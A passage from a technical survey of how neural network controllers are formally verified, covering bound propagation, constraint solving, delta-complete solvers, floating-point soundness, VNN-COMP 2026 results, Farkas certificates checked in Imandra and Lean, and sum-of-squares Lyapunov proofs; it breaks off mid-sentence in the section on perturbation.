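Linear bound propagation avoids this loss by writing the bounds as linear functions of x. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how alpha,beta-CROWN does this. The tool computes coefficients a and b such that F(x) ≥ a·x + b everywhere in the box. It then minimises the right-hand side by taking the lower end of each coordinate with a positive coefficient and the upper end of each with a negative one. If the minimum is positive, the tool has verified the box. On a box of positive states, neither ReLU's input in the two-neuron controller changes sign, so the linear bounds give exactly x/2.

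The tool loses precision only at nonlinear operations. Suppose the input z of a ReLU ranges from −1 to 3. The tool bounds the ReLU from above by the line 0.75(z + 1), which meets it at both ends of the range but is 0.75 too high at z = 0. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. The tool adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final lower bound, and the "alpha" in its name refers to them.

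If the bound is still inconclusive, the tool splits the problem. It can cut the box in two, or consider z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 separately, which makes the ReLU linear in each case. The "beta" refers to how it includes these case conditions in the bounds. This procedure, called branch and bound, continues until the tool has verified every piece, found a counterexample or run out of time. A graphics processor (GPU) can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The tool also has linear bounds for sines and other smooth functions, so the plant need not be piecewise linear.

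All of these computations use 32-bit or 64-bit floating point. The underlying library, PyTorch, rounds to the nearest representable number rather than outward (lower bounds down, upper bounds up).

### Constraint solving

Marabou, the verifier that supplied the axiom in the vancomycin proof, represents a network as a system of constraints. Each neuron has one variable for its input and one for its output. Linear equations connect the layers, and each ReLU constraint relates a neuron's input variable to its output variable. The user then adds the negation of the desired property. For the crosswind car, the negation is that some allowed sensor readings s and p give either y + 2s − p ≥ 1.25 or y + 2s − p ≤ −1.25.

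Marabou first ignores the ReLU links and applies the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. If the linear constraints have no solution, there is no counterexample. If simplex finds a solution that violates a ReLU link, Marabou tries to repair the values, or splits that neuron into an active case (output equals input) and an inactive case (output is zero). With n neurons there can be 2^n combinations of cases, but bounds on the inputs often rule out one of a neuron's two cases in advance.

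This search would be complete for ReLU networks if it used exact arithmetic. But Marabou runs the simplex method in 64-bit floating point, without outward rounding, and uses small tolerances to decide whether a constraint holds. An "unsat" result therefore does not strictly prove that the exact constraints have no solution.

General optimisation software can do the same job. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use IBM's solver CPLEX. If a ReLU's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, they write z = y − s, where y is the output, and add a variable q that can only be 0 or 1:

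0 ≤ y ≤ u·q and 0 ≤ s ≤ −l·(1 − q).

Setting q = 1 forces s = 0, so the output equals the input, while setting q = 0 forces the output to zero. The solver maximises V(g(x)) − V(x) on each cell of the domain, and a negative maximum verifies the cell. For a plant that is not piecewise linear, the method uses linear bounds from alpha,beta-CROWN. CPLEX also computes in floating point with tolerances.

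### What "delta-sat" means

The solver dReal accepts formulas with polynomials, exponentials and trigonometric functions over a bounded region. No algorithm can decide all such formulas exactly, so dReal solves an easier problem. The user chooses a number δ > 0 and gets one of two answers:

- "unsat": the formula has no solution
- "delta-sat": the formula has a solution if every inequality may miss by up to δ

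Methods with this guarantee are called delta-complete. To verify a Lyapunov condition, the user asks the verifier for a state in B where V(g(x)) − V(x) ≥ 0. "Unsat" proves that V falls everywhere in B. "Delta-sat" means only that V(g(x)) − V(x) ≥ −δ at some state. That state may be a real counterexample, or V may fall there by at most δ.

In the two-neuron loop, V falls by 0.75x² at a positive state x. With δ = 0.001, any box that includes a positive state below about 0.036 can produce "delta-sat", even though V falls at every positive state. A smaller δ reduces this range but usually takes longer. "Unsat" and "delta-sat" can both be correct for the same formula, as with the tolerant comparison of constructive reals, so borderline cases don't have to be decided exactly.

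dReal evaluates the constraints with intervals, discards parts of the region that cannot contain a solution, and splits what remains. It rounds every interval outward, so rounding cannot remove a real solution. An "unsat" answer therefore holds for the exact function, provided the solver and its interval library contain no errors.

### Reachability tools for closed loops

Other tools enclose all the states that a closed loop can reach from a given starting set. At each control step, they bound the network's possible actions, enclose every solution of the plant's differential equation until the next step, and start the next step from that enclosure. Each enclosure is somewhat larger than the true set, and the excess carries over into the next step.

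Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, report on the neural controller category of ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition. Four tools took part, on 12 benchmarks and the same hardware:

- CORA represents sets as polynomial zonotopes, which are the values of a polynomial whose parameters each vary between fixed limits.
- JuliaReach uses ordinary zonotopes, where the dependence on the parameters is linear, for the network. For the plant it uses Taylor models, which are polynomials with an interval that bounds the error.
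- CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the plant.
- immrax builds a larger system, a single trajectory of which gives bounds on all trajectories of the original one.

In the benchmarks, the controller holds each action for a fixed period. immrax models the controller as acting continuously, so its results apply to a slightly different closed loop.

These tools round outward in only part of the computation, so their guarantees for the whole loop do not fully account for rounding error. JuliaReach analyses the plant with outward-rounded interval arithmetic, but its zonotopes use ordinary floating point, as do CORA's. CROWN-Reach and immrax compute their network bounds in PyTorch and JAX, which round to nearest.

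The time horizons are short:

| Benchmark | Controller | Requirement | Horizon | Control steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Five layers of 20 neurons | Keep a safe distance after the car ahead brakes | 5 s | 50 |
| Cart with a rotating weight, ReLU controller | Three hidden layers | Keep all four state variables between −2 and 2 | 20 s | 20 |
| Cart with a rotating weight, sigmoid controllers | Three hidden layers of 20 neurons | Reach a target set | 5 s | 10 |
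| Unicycle model of a car | One hidden layer of 500 neurons | Reach a target set | 10 s | 50 |

The starting sets are also small. The unicycle's is 0.05 wide in each position coordinate and 0.01 wide in angle and speed. Verifying the 20-second benchmark doesn't establish how the system behaves after 20 seconds, unless someone also proves that the final set leads back into a set already covered.

### Why bounds fail at the equilibrium

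At an equilibrium, g(x) = x, so V(x) − V(g(x)) = 0. Any valid lower bound on this difference over a box containing the equilibrium is therefore at most zero, so the verifier cannot prove the strict inequality on that box, however long it runs.

Boxes near zero can pass, but they have to shrink as they get closer to it. Suppose the verifier is given g(x) = x/2 for the two-neuron loop and checks a box [a, b] of positive states. If it bounds the two copies of V separately, it gets V(g(x)) ≤ b²/4 and V(x) ≥ a², so the box passes only if b²/4 < a², which means b < 2a. Boxes whose upper end is 1.9 times the lower end pass, and 22 of them cover the states from 1 down to one millionth, but no finite number of them reaches zero.

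The choice of bounds affects the number of boxes but not the outcome. Plain intervals that treat the plant and controller terms separately require b < (17/12)a, so reaching one millionth takes 42 boxes with b = 1.4a. With the best linear bounds on the two squares, b can be almost 14 times a, and six boxes are enough.

One remedy is to allow a small tolerance. The example code in the tutorial by Li and colleagues checks

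V(g(x)) − V(x) + 0.1·V(x) < 10^(−6).

For the two-neuron loop, the box from 0 to 0.0019 now passes, and ten boxes of ratio 1.89 cover the rest of the way to 1. But this condition guarantees that V falls only where V(x) ≥ 10^(−5). A trajectory that stays in the verified region approaches the set where V is at most 10^(−5), but it need not converge to the equilibrium. The tutorial first presents a simplified condition, V(g(x)) − V(x) < ε, which omits the essential term 0.1·V(x) and so would allow V to rise by almost ε at every step.

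A more common remedy is to leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Ledesma Martin and Pauli do this and state that the result can give "practical stability", where trajectories end up close to the equilibrium, but does not establish asymptotic stability. Their theorem about the region of attraction assumes that V falls at every state except the equilibrium, and the numerical check does not establish this inside the excluded neighbourhood.

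They then enlarge the verified region ring by ring, checking only the new states each time. A discrete trajectory can jump out of the region in one step, so they also take a larger box that contains every possible next state and compute c*, the smallest value of V between the two boxes. If V starts below c* and falls, the next state cannot lie between the boxes, so it remains in the verified region.

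Li, Zhong and colleagues, in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, choose the excluded set more carefully. Their V is the output of a network and need not be exactly zero at the equilibrium, so they exclude a sublevel set of V. For 0 < c₁ < c₂, they check two conditions in continuous time:

- V falls wherever it lies between c₁ and c₂ inside the domain.
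- Wherever V ≤ c₂ on the edge of the domain, the motion points inwards.

They prove that the sets V ≤ c₁ and V ≤ c₂ are then both invariant, and that every trajectory starting in the larger set enters the smaller one in finite time. Excluding an arbitrary box gives no such guarantee, since a trajectory could enter the box and leave it again. A trajectory could still circle inside the smaller set forever, so proving convergence to the equilibrium requires a separate argument there, such as the algebraic identity that covers every state of the two-neuron loop, including zero.

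### How rounding can produce a wrong "verified"

A network with one hidden unit shows how a verifier can go wrong:

h = max(x + 16,777,216, 0), y = h − 16,777,216.

For x between 0 and 1, the exact output is y = x. But 32-bit floating point cannot represent 16,777,217, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216. A verifier that uses 32-bit numbers and rounds to nearest therefore computes limits of 0 and 0 for y, and "verifies" the false claim that y < 0.5. With outward rounding, the upper limit of h becomes 16,777,218, the limits for y are 0 and 2, and the verifier returns "unknown".

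The claim is true for code that evaluates the same network in 32-bit arithmetic with the operations in this order, because that code always returns 0. The verifier's answer is wrong only for the exact network.

Around 2020, Jia and Rinard showed that this weakness also affects verifiers for image classifiers. They constructed inputs that a network misclassified even though a verifier had ruled out such errors. Their attack exploited the difference between the exact arithmetic that the verification method assumes and the floating-point arithmetic used in practice.

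Developers and competition organisers have since responded in several ways, one of which is to round more carefully. The developers of PyRAT, a French verifier based on zonotopes, claimed floating-point soundness in the competition report by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 they limited the claim to CPUs, and their entry in that year's competition ran on a machine with a GPU.

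Another response is to test verifiers on problems with known answers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe two such benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. SAT ReLU encodes logic puzzles with known solutions as networks, and SoundnessBench includes networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers also want tools to eventually supply checkable proofs of their "unsat" answers.

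| Tool | What it rounds | Outward? | What "verified" covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha,beta-CROWN | All bounds | No | The exact function, if the margin exceeds the rounding error |
| Marabou | Simplex steps and bounds | No | The exact network, if neither rounding nor tolerances affect the answer |
| PyRAT | Zonotope bounds | On a CPU, according to its developers | The exact network, when run on a CPU |
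| dReal | Interval ends | Yes | The exact formula |
| JuliaReach | Plant and network enclosures | For the plant only | The closed loop up to the horizon, if rounding in the network step does not matter |

A large margin makes a wrong answer less likely. If the verifier reports a lower bound of 0.1 and the accumulated error is around 10^(−6), rounding is not a practical concern. But the answer is not a theorem until someone proves a bound on the accumulated error. The margin also shrinks to zero near the equilibrium.

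### Results from VNN-COMP 2026

VNN-COMP compares verifiers on neural networks alone and does not follow a closed loop through time. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 3,618 problems. Marabou did not take part.

The LSNC-ReLU benchmark concerns the Lyapunov stability of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with a neural controller and a neural Lyapunov function V. The quadrotor's dynamics are a small ReLU network trained to approximate the usual equations, so that the problem contains no trigonometric functions. A "verified" answer therefore applies only to this approximation. To extend it to the original equations, someone would have to bound the approximation error and show that V still decreases despite that error. The combined network has six inputs and, by the organisers' count, only 275 parameters.

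Each of the 80 problems concerns a randomly chosen ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂, which excludes the equilibrium. Alpha,beta-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 80, verifying 68 and finding counterexamples for 12. Alpha,beta-CROWN took 13 to 16 seconds to verify a ring, and Vibecheck took 9 to 12. NNV found nine counterexamples and PyRAT found eight, but neither verified any rings.

The results show no sign of a wrong "safe" answer on this benchmark. The only penalties went to Agate, whose developer reported a bug that made its counterexamples invalid. Agreement between two tools is still limited evidence, because both use similar linear bounds and could share a weakness.

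Wrong "safe" answers are hard to count across the whole competition because the totals published by Ladner and colleagues combine wrong answers with missing counterexamples. Alpha,beta-CROWN has one penalty of either kind, on SoundnessBench. NeuralSAT has 94, eight of them on SoundnessBench, while Vibecheck and PyRAT have none in the main track.

A "safe" answer also counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of 200 image-recognition problems, ACT reported that all 200 were safe and received full marks, while alpha,beta-CROWN verified only 123. But the benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers.

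Rounding also complicates judging counterexamples. The organisers run each one through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks that also uses floating point. The input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses the specification by no more than 10^(−4), the tool still gets full points, but its answer cannot count against a tool that reported "verified".

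As a result, tools can give opposite answers and both earn points. On an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 problems, alpha,beta-CROWN verified 34 and reported counterexamples for the other 16. Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported counterexamples for 17. The tools must therefore have given opposite answers on at least one problem, yet none was penalised. The tolerance rule would explain this. For a ReLU network with a piecewise linear specification, exact rational arithmetic can settle whether a proposed counterexample is real, since this requires evaluating only one input.

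### Size, speed and automation

Numerical verifiers can handle much larger networks than proof assistants can. At VNN-COMP 2026, alpha,beta-CROWN verified all 18 problems for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, while the vancomycin controller has fewer than 10,000. Image problems that change only a few pixels can be easier than the network's size suggests, but no published proof inside a proof assistant covers a network close to the size of that classifier.

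Verifiers are also becoming faster. In the NeurIPS paper, Li and colleagues extended alpha,beta-CROWN to the derivatives that appear in continuous-time Lyapunov conditions. On the systems they could verify, the extended tool was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal. However, only dReal rounds outward, so the two tools do not offer the same guarantee. For the 2025 competition, alpha,beta-CROWN gained a method that discards parts of a region earlier. According to Kaulen and colleagues, this method can cut the problem size and the running time by more than half when verifying neural Lyapunov functions.

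These tools take little manual work to use. An engineer describes the plant, controller and V in Python, and can often check a different property by changing only a few lines. Researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to build Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the competition.

Verifiers are also useful when the claim is false, because they can return a counterexample, a state where V does not fall. A failed attempt in a proof assistant may mean that the theorem is wrong or only that nobody has found the proof yet. Ledesma Martin and Pauli feed counterexamples back into training, as in the loop Abate describes, and retrain the controller along with V.

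## Checking a numerical verifier's answer in a proof assistant

Proving a whole numerical verifier correct is rarely practical. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) calls it close to infeasible for mature verifiers, because they are large libraries that run on many platforms. Checking each answer is much easier. The verifier still searches in floating point, but it also exports a certificate, which a small checker verifies in exact arithmetic. Only the checker needs a proof of correctness. A bug or rounding error in the search can make the check fail, but it cannot produce a false theorem.

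A counterexample is enough to certify a "falsified" answer, but a "verified" answer is harder to certify. In 2022 Isac and colleagues showed how to certify Marabou's "verified" answers using the Farkas lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities.

### Refuting a set of inequalities

By the Farkas lemma, a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some sum of them with nonnegative weights is an obviously false inequality, such as 0 ≤ −1. These weights, called multipliers, are the certificate that no solution exists.

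Take a network with a single neuron, y = max(x, 0), and inputs from −1 to 1. The claim is that y < 11/10. To prove it, the verifier assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction from three inequalities:

| Inequality | Source | Rearranged | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 11/10 | Opposite of the claim | −y ≤ −11/10 | 1 |
| y ≤ (x + 1)/2 | Upper line for the ReLU | y − x/2 ≤ 1/2 | 1 |
| x ≤ 1 | Input range | x ≤ 1 | 1/2 |

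In the weighted sum, x and y cancel on the left, and the right-hand side is −11/10 + 1/2 + 1/2 = −1/10. The sum is therefore 0 ≤ −1/10, which is false, so no input between −1 and 1 gives an output of 11/10 or more.

For a general input range from l < 0 to u > 0, the linear upper bound is y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l). This bound needs a proof too, but one proof covers every neuron in every network.

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, gives the general checker in pseudocode. Write the inequalities as Av ≤ b, where v lists all the variables, and the multipliers as a vector λ. The checker rejects the certificate in any of these cases:

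- some entry of λ is negative
- λᵀA is not exactly zero, so the variables do not cancel
- λᵀb is zero or positive, so the sum is not a contradiction

Otherwise the checker accepts. This is sound because if some v satisfied Av ≤ b, multiplying by λᵀ would give the contradiction 0 = λᵀAv ≤ λᵀb < 0. The checker only multiplies, adds and compares fractions, and it doesn't matter how the solver found λ. Gokavarapu also proves that every system with d variables and no solution has a certificate that uses at most d + 1 of the inequalities, so certificates can be much shorter than the list of constraints.

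The same argument works for constructive reals, with one extra step. The refutation shows that y ≥ 11/10 is impossible, but a constructive proof of y < 11/10 also needs a witness, which is a positive lower bound on 11/10 − y. The multipliers provide one. Adding only the last two rows of the table gives y ≤ 1, so 11/10 − y is at least 1/10.

### Case splits form a tree

Linear inequalities describe a ReLU only approximately, so a single refutation is often not enough. The two-neuron controller shows why. Let p = max(x, 0) and q = max(−x, 0), so that the next state is

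g = (6/5)x − (7/10)p + (9/10)q.

The claim that g > −1/3 whenever x is between −1 and 1 is true, since the lowest value of g is −3/10, at x = −1. But the linear constraints on p are p ≥ 0, p ≥ x and p ≤ (x + 1)/2, and these allow x = 0, p = 1/2 and q = 0, which gives g = −7/20. Although the network never produces these values, they satisfy all the linear constraints, so no multipliers can refute g ≤ −1/3.

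The verifier therefore splits on the sign of x:

- If x ≥ 0, then p = x and g = x/2 + (9/10)q. Add g ≤ −1/3, 1/2 times −x ≤ 0, and 9/10 times −q ≤ 0. The left side cancels, leaving 0 ≤ −1/3.
- If x ≤ 0, then p = 0 and g = (6/5)x + (9/10)q. Add g ≤ −1/3, 9/10 times −x − q ≤ 0, and 3/10 times −x ≤ 1. The left side cancels, leaving 0 ≤ −1/30.

The certificate is now a tree. The root holds the split, and each of the two leaves holds a list of multipliers. In a larger network, each case can split again on another neuron. The checker confirms that the two cases at every split cover all possibilities, passes the added constraints down the tree, and checks the multipliers at every leaf. With many neurons, a certificate can be very large even though each leaf is easy to check.

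This case split also works for constructive reals, because the bounds proved at the leaves, g ≥ 0 and g ≥ −3/10, are non-strict. So g ≥ −3/10 for every real x in the range, and the gap of 1/30 between −3/10 and −1/3 is a witness that g > −1/3.

A refutation may use only some of the assumptions made on the way to its leaf. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a solver that stores the assumptions a refutation needs, together with its multipliers. Those assumptions can't all be true, so if another branch contains all of them, the solver can close it without searching it.

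Marabou also shortens its trees with lemmas that tighten the bounds on a neuron. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives an example in which a neuron's input is b₂ = −2f₁, where f₁ is the output of another ReLU. Since f₁ ≥ 0, a weighted sum gives b₂ ≤ 0. The neuron's output is therefore zero, with no case split. This last step relies on a property of ReLU rather than a weighted sum, so a checker needs a separate, proved rule for it.

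### When rounded multipliers fail the check

A solver that computes in floating point exports rounded multipliers. In 32-bit arithmetic, the nearest number to 9/10 is too small by about 2.4 × 10^(−8), and the nearest to 3/10 is too large by about 1.2 × 10^(−8). With these multipliers in the leaf for x ≤ 0, the left side no longer cancels. What remains is approximately

(1.2 × 10^(−8))x + (2.4 × 10^(−8))q ≤ −0.0333.

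Gokavarapu's checker rejects this certificate because the coefficients are not exactly zero, although the claim is true and the multipliers are almost right.

The bounds on the variables can repair the certificate. Since x ≥ −1 and q ≥ 0, the left side is at least −1.2 × 10^(−8), so the inequality is still impossible. A program can make the certificate valid by adding small multiples of −x ≤ 1 and −q ≤ 0 that cancel the remainder exactly. Nobody has to trust this program, because the checker examines its output.

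In Marabou's format, the checker itself compensates for rounding errors in the solver's multipliers. The solver exports multipliers only for the equations that describe the network, and every variable has a lower and an upper bound. The checker uses the multipliers to combine these equations in exact arithmetic, then takes the worst case for each remaining variable within its bounds. A rounding error therefore reduces the margin slightly but does not invalidate the certificate.

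The repair fails if the margin is smaller than the rounding error. The user can then split the leaf further or solve it again in exact arithmetic. A true claim can fail the check, but a false one always fails. For example, a 32-bit verifier wrongly reports that y < 0.5 for the earlier network with h = max(x + 16,777,216, 0) and y = h − 16,777,216. The input x = 1 satisfies all the constraints, including the negated claim, y ≥ 0.5, so no multipliers can pass an exact check.

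### A proved checker for Marabou

Isac and colleagues wrote their original certificate checker in C++ using floating-point arithmetic, and nobody had proved it correct. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents a new checker written in Imandra, which lets users write a program, prove theorems about it and run it in the same language. Komendantskaya describes the new checker as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

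A query is the system of constraints that Marabou has to solve. It contains variables for each ReLU's input z, its output f, and the difference f − z. An inactive ReLU has f = 0 and z ≤ 0, and an active one has f − z = 0 and z ≥ 0. Because the difference has its own variable, a case split changes only the bounds on variables, and the linear equations stay the same throughout the tree.

Desmartin and colleagues prove that if the checker accepts a tree, the query has no solution. The proof is by induction on the tree. The leaf case uses only the easy direction of the Farkas lemma, which is that a valid certificate rules out a solution. The split case shows that every solution of the parent query also solves one of the two smaller queries. The code also checks that each ReLU split refers to a ReLU constraint that occurs in the query.

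Imandra computes with exact numbers of any size, so the checker does not round. Desmartin and colleagues tested it on two sets of queries, leaving out certificates of 5 MB or more. Both checkers accepted every certificate. The times are averages per query:

| | Collision avoidance | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs in the network | 137 | 32 |
| Certificates checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou's search | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
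| C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Checking in Imandra took four to five times as long as the search, and roughly 900 to 8,000 times as long as checking in C++. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to exact arithmetic and to storing vectors as lists, which are easy to reason about but slow to access. They expect a better data structure to help considerably, because most entries in these vectors are zero.

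For comparison, the vancomycin controller has 192 ReLUs, not many more than the collision-avoidance network. A checked certificate could therefore plausibly replace the axiom that its safety proof takes from Marabou. Three gaps remain:

- Desmartin and colleagues turned off Marabou's bound-tightening lemmas for the tests. They have written the corresponding rules in Imandra but not proved them sound, and Marabou needs the lemmas for larger problems.
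- Marabou solves some queries during preprocessing, before the search begins, and exports no certificate for them.
- The theorem is about the query, not the network file. The query already contains bounds for every hidden neuron, calculated from the input range. If one of these bounds is slightly too tight, the theorem is still true of the query, but the query leaves out some of the network's real behaviour.

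The last gap also affects the translation from a specification to a query. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend the proof to this translation with a verified compiler from languages such as Vehicle.

### Replaying a verifier's bounds in Lean

*TorchLean* addresses the gap between the network file and the theorem more directly. Engineers usually train a network in PyTorch, export it to ONNX and give that file to a verifier. Each conversion can change the network slightly, for example by padding an image differently. *TorchLean* represents the network as a graph in Lean, where each node is an operation such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU. Lean defines what each operation means, and the graph can be evaluated over real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals. *TorchLean* uses this one graph to run the network, compute its gradients and bound its outputs.

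Its certificates also differ from Marabou's. An outside solver such as alpha,beta-CROWN exports a file that contains, for each node:

- an interval for the input of each ReLU
- linear lower and upper bounds in terms of the network's inputs
- the slope α of the lower line for each ReLU that can change sign
- optionally, a mark for each ReLU that is always active or always inactive

The Lean checker goes through the graph in order, recomputes each node's bounds from those of earlier nodes, and compares them with those in the file. If the solver has split the region, the checker must also confirm that the pieces cover it. This takes more work than adding up inequalities, but the checker skips the slow search for good slopes and splits. Slopes can be rounded safely because every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line.

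*TorchLean* reports results for 30 problems about networks that recognise handwritten digits:

| Where the bounds were computed | Method | Problems verified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Intervals | 0 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | Linear bounds | 6 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | Linear bounds with imported slopes | 6 | 14.21 s |
| Outside solver, CPU | Linear bounds with optimised slopes | 13 | 8.39 s |
| Outside solver, GPU | Linear bounds with optimised slopes | 13 | 7.67 s |

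Importing slopes made Lean faster but did not let it verify any more problems. To match the outside solver's 13 results, the checker would probably also need tighter bounds on the hidden neurons or a list of case splits. Those 13 results count as checked only once Lean has replayed the solver's bounds.

The Lean rows also have a weakness, because the checker ran them in ordinary 64-bit floating point. Lean's kernel has no definition of the operations on Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, so it cannot calculate with them. *TorchLean* distinguishes "proved" results, which are Lean theorems, from "checked" results, for which a program written in Lean has accepted a certificate. The six digit problems are "checked" results.

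### What the controller study establishes

The same distinction matters for the neural controller in *TorchLean*. The study follows the two-stage method of Li and colleagues. The first stage trains a controller and a Lyapunov function V, and the second searches for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions and retrains on them. With the same starting weights, the second stage took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in Lean, roughly 80,000 times as long. A positive loss marks a possible violation, and 9 of the 10 candidate states had one in Python, compared with 7 in Lean.

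Both times are for the search, not for checking a proof. Lean was slow because it ran the search on a model of 32-bit arithmetic that defines every operation bit by bit. The search need not run this way, since a certificate is equally good whichever program finds it. Lean also computed an upper bound of about 0.187 on the loss over a small box of inputs. Because this bound is positive, it does not rule out a violation in the box.

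The appendix includes a short function for checking the Lyapunov conditions. For each box of states, it takes lower and upper bounds on V and on V's rate of change, then tests whether the lower bound on V is at least zero and the upper bound on the rate of change is at most −ρ, for a chosen ρ. All these numbers have the type Float, Lean's 64-bit floating-point type. The listing is labelled schematic, so the working code may differ, but the printed check is a program that returns "true", and Lean's kernel cannot evaluate it.

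An answer of "true" shows that the comparisons succeeded for every box in the list. It does not show that the boxes cover the region, since an empty list would also pass, so another part of the certificate has to establish coverage. It also does not show that the bounds are valid, which depends on how the earlier steps rounded.

Another schematic listing computes the slope and offset of a ReLU's upper line in Float. For inputs from −1 to 2, both are exactly 2/3, which 64-bit arithmetic rounds down. At x = 2, the rounded line is about 10^(−16) below the ReLU, so it is not an upper bound. An error this small rarely changes an answer, but a proof has to account for it.

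*TorchLean* already contains most of what a repair would need. It has interval arithmetic built on the bit-level model, with proofs that each computed interval encloses the true value. If the Lyapunov check used fractions or these intervals, the kernel could evaluate it. A theorem could then relate an accepted list of boxes to the behaviour of V.

### Checking in the kernel or in a compiled program

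For a small certificate, a proof assistant can write out the whole argument as a proof term, with one step for each multiplication and addition. Lean's linarith tactic does this by searching for multipliers with an untrusted procedure and then building a proof that the kernel checks. Given the three inequalities, it can prove the single-neuron example in one line.

Proof terms of this kind become too long for certificates with thousands of leaves. The usual alternative is to write the checker as a function in the proof assistant and prove once that whenever it returns "true", the claim holds. For a particular certificate, it then remains to show that the function returns "true". There are several ways to do this in Lean:

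| Method | What the user gets | What has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel evaluates the checker (*decide +kernel*) | A theorem | The kernel |
| Lean compiles and runs the checker, then accepts its answer (*native_decide*) | A theorem with an extra axiom | The kernel, the compiler and the compiled code |
| The user runs the checker as an ordinary program | A printed answer | The compiler and the compiled code |

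Compiled code is much faster, but a compiler is a large program, and an error in it could let a certificate that should be rejected produce a theorem. Rocq's virtual machine similarly gains speed by adding code that must be trusted. The Imandra result relies on a proved theorem about the checker, but the checker itself runs as an ordinary program on each certificate, so the answer to a particular query also depends on the software that runs it.

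A recent proof in geometry shows how far kernel evaluation can scale. Keller (2026), in *Improved bounds for universal convex covers of unit arcs*, studies how small a convex region can be if it must fit every curve of length 1. The method closely resembles a neural network verifier's. To show that every such region has area at least 0.239, a program searches in floating point, splits a nine-dimensional box into smaller boxes until it can bound the area on each, and exports the result as a tree with 526,164 leaves.

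Lean's kernel checks every leaf in exact arithmetic. All interval endpoints are multiples of 2^(−56), rounded outward. The checker has proved bounds for square roots, sines and cosines, which also appear in many plant models. Generating this tree took 1 hour and 24 minutes, and checking it took 3 hours and 56 minutes on a machine with 64 logical processors. A second certificate, for an upper bound on the area, has 12,663 leaves with rational multipliers similar to those in a Farkas certificate. Checking it took 59 minutes.

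Keller's proof does not use *native_decide*, and the final theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The build fails if any other axiom appears. One of the three is classical choice, so the theorem is classical, although the numerical checks need only whole numbers and fractions. Keller relied heavily on AI tools to find the proof and write it in Lean, which suggests that building such a checker no longer has to take months of a specialist's time.

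The larger tree took about 0.03 seconds per leaf, using all processors. The polynomials at each leaf have 12 variables and at most 79 coefficients. The quadrotor benchmark from VNN-COMP has 275 parameters, so the kernel could probably check several hundred thousand boxes for it within a day. The vancomycin controller has almost 9,000 weights, so each leaf would take far longer, and a kernel-checked proof would need either far fewer leaves or a faster checker.

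## Proving stability with a Lyapunov function in constructive arithmetic

A verifier that works box by box cannot prove that V strictly decreases on a box containing the equilibrium, because V does not change at the equilibrium. An algebraic identity avoids this problem. If V(x) − V(g(x)) equals a sum of squares of polynomials, it is nonnegative at every state, and a proof assistant can confirm the identity by expanding both sides and comparing coefficients.

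Devadze, Magron and Streif use sum-of-squares identities to prove stability in Minlog. A numerical solver computes a Lyapunov function and a sum of squares, but rounding introduces small errors. A second step corrects the squares so that the identity holds exactly in fractions. Minlog then checks the identity, and a theorem about constructive reals (sequences of fractions with a known rate of convergence) shows that it implies stability. The method applies to closed loops described by polynomials, so it does not apply directly to neural controllers, where even a single ReLU is not a polynomial.

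### How a solver finds a Lyapunov function

A polynomial p is a sum of squares exactly when p(x) = m(x)ᵀQm(x), where m(x) is a list of monomials, such as x, y and x², and Q is a positive semidefinite matrix. Positive semidefinite means that Q is symmetric and vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Comparing coefficients on both sides gives linear equations for the entries of Q. The search for Q is therefore a semidefinite program, which is an optimisation problem that combines linear equations with the condition that a matrix is positive semidefinite. Because g is fixed, V(x) − V(g(x)) is linear in the unknown coefficients of V, so one program can search for V and the squares together.

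For example, take a plant with two states:

x(k+1) = (3/2)x(k) + u(k), y(k+1) = y(k)/2 + x(k)²/2.

The controller u = −x gives a closed loop that sends (x, y) to (x/2, y/2 + x²/2). The simplest candidate, x² + y², rises at some states where x is large. Adding x⁴ fixes this. With V = x² + y² + x⁴, the decrease in one step is

D = (3/4)x² + (3/4)y² − (1/2)x²y + (11/16)x⁴.

The solver has to write D as a sum of squares built from x, y and x².

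This search can fail even if the loop is stable. Some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. The best-known example is Motzkin's polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1. In 2011 Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo found a polynomial system in continuous time that is asymptotically stable from every starting state but has no polynomial Lyapunov function.

### Perturbation and absorption

Because the solver computes in floating point, its squares add up to something close to D, but not to D itself. The correction starts before the solver looks for squares, by setting a small part of D aside. This is the perturbation step. Setting aside (x² + y² + x⁴)/16 leaves

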